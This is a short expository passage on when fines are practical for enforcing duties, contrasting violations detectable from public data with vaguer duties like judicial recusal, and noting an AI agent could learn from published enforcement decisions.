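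Fines are easiest to use when a program can recognise a violation from public data, as it can with market shares. For vaguer duties, such as a judge's duty to step aside, someone has to decide whether each case is a violation. An AI agent could learn from those decisions if the institution publishes them in enough detail to show which of the agent's actions it objects to.
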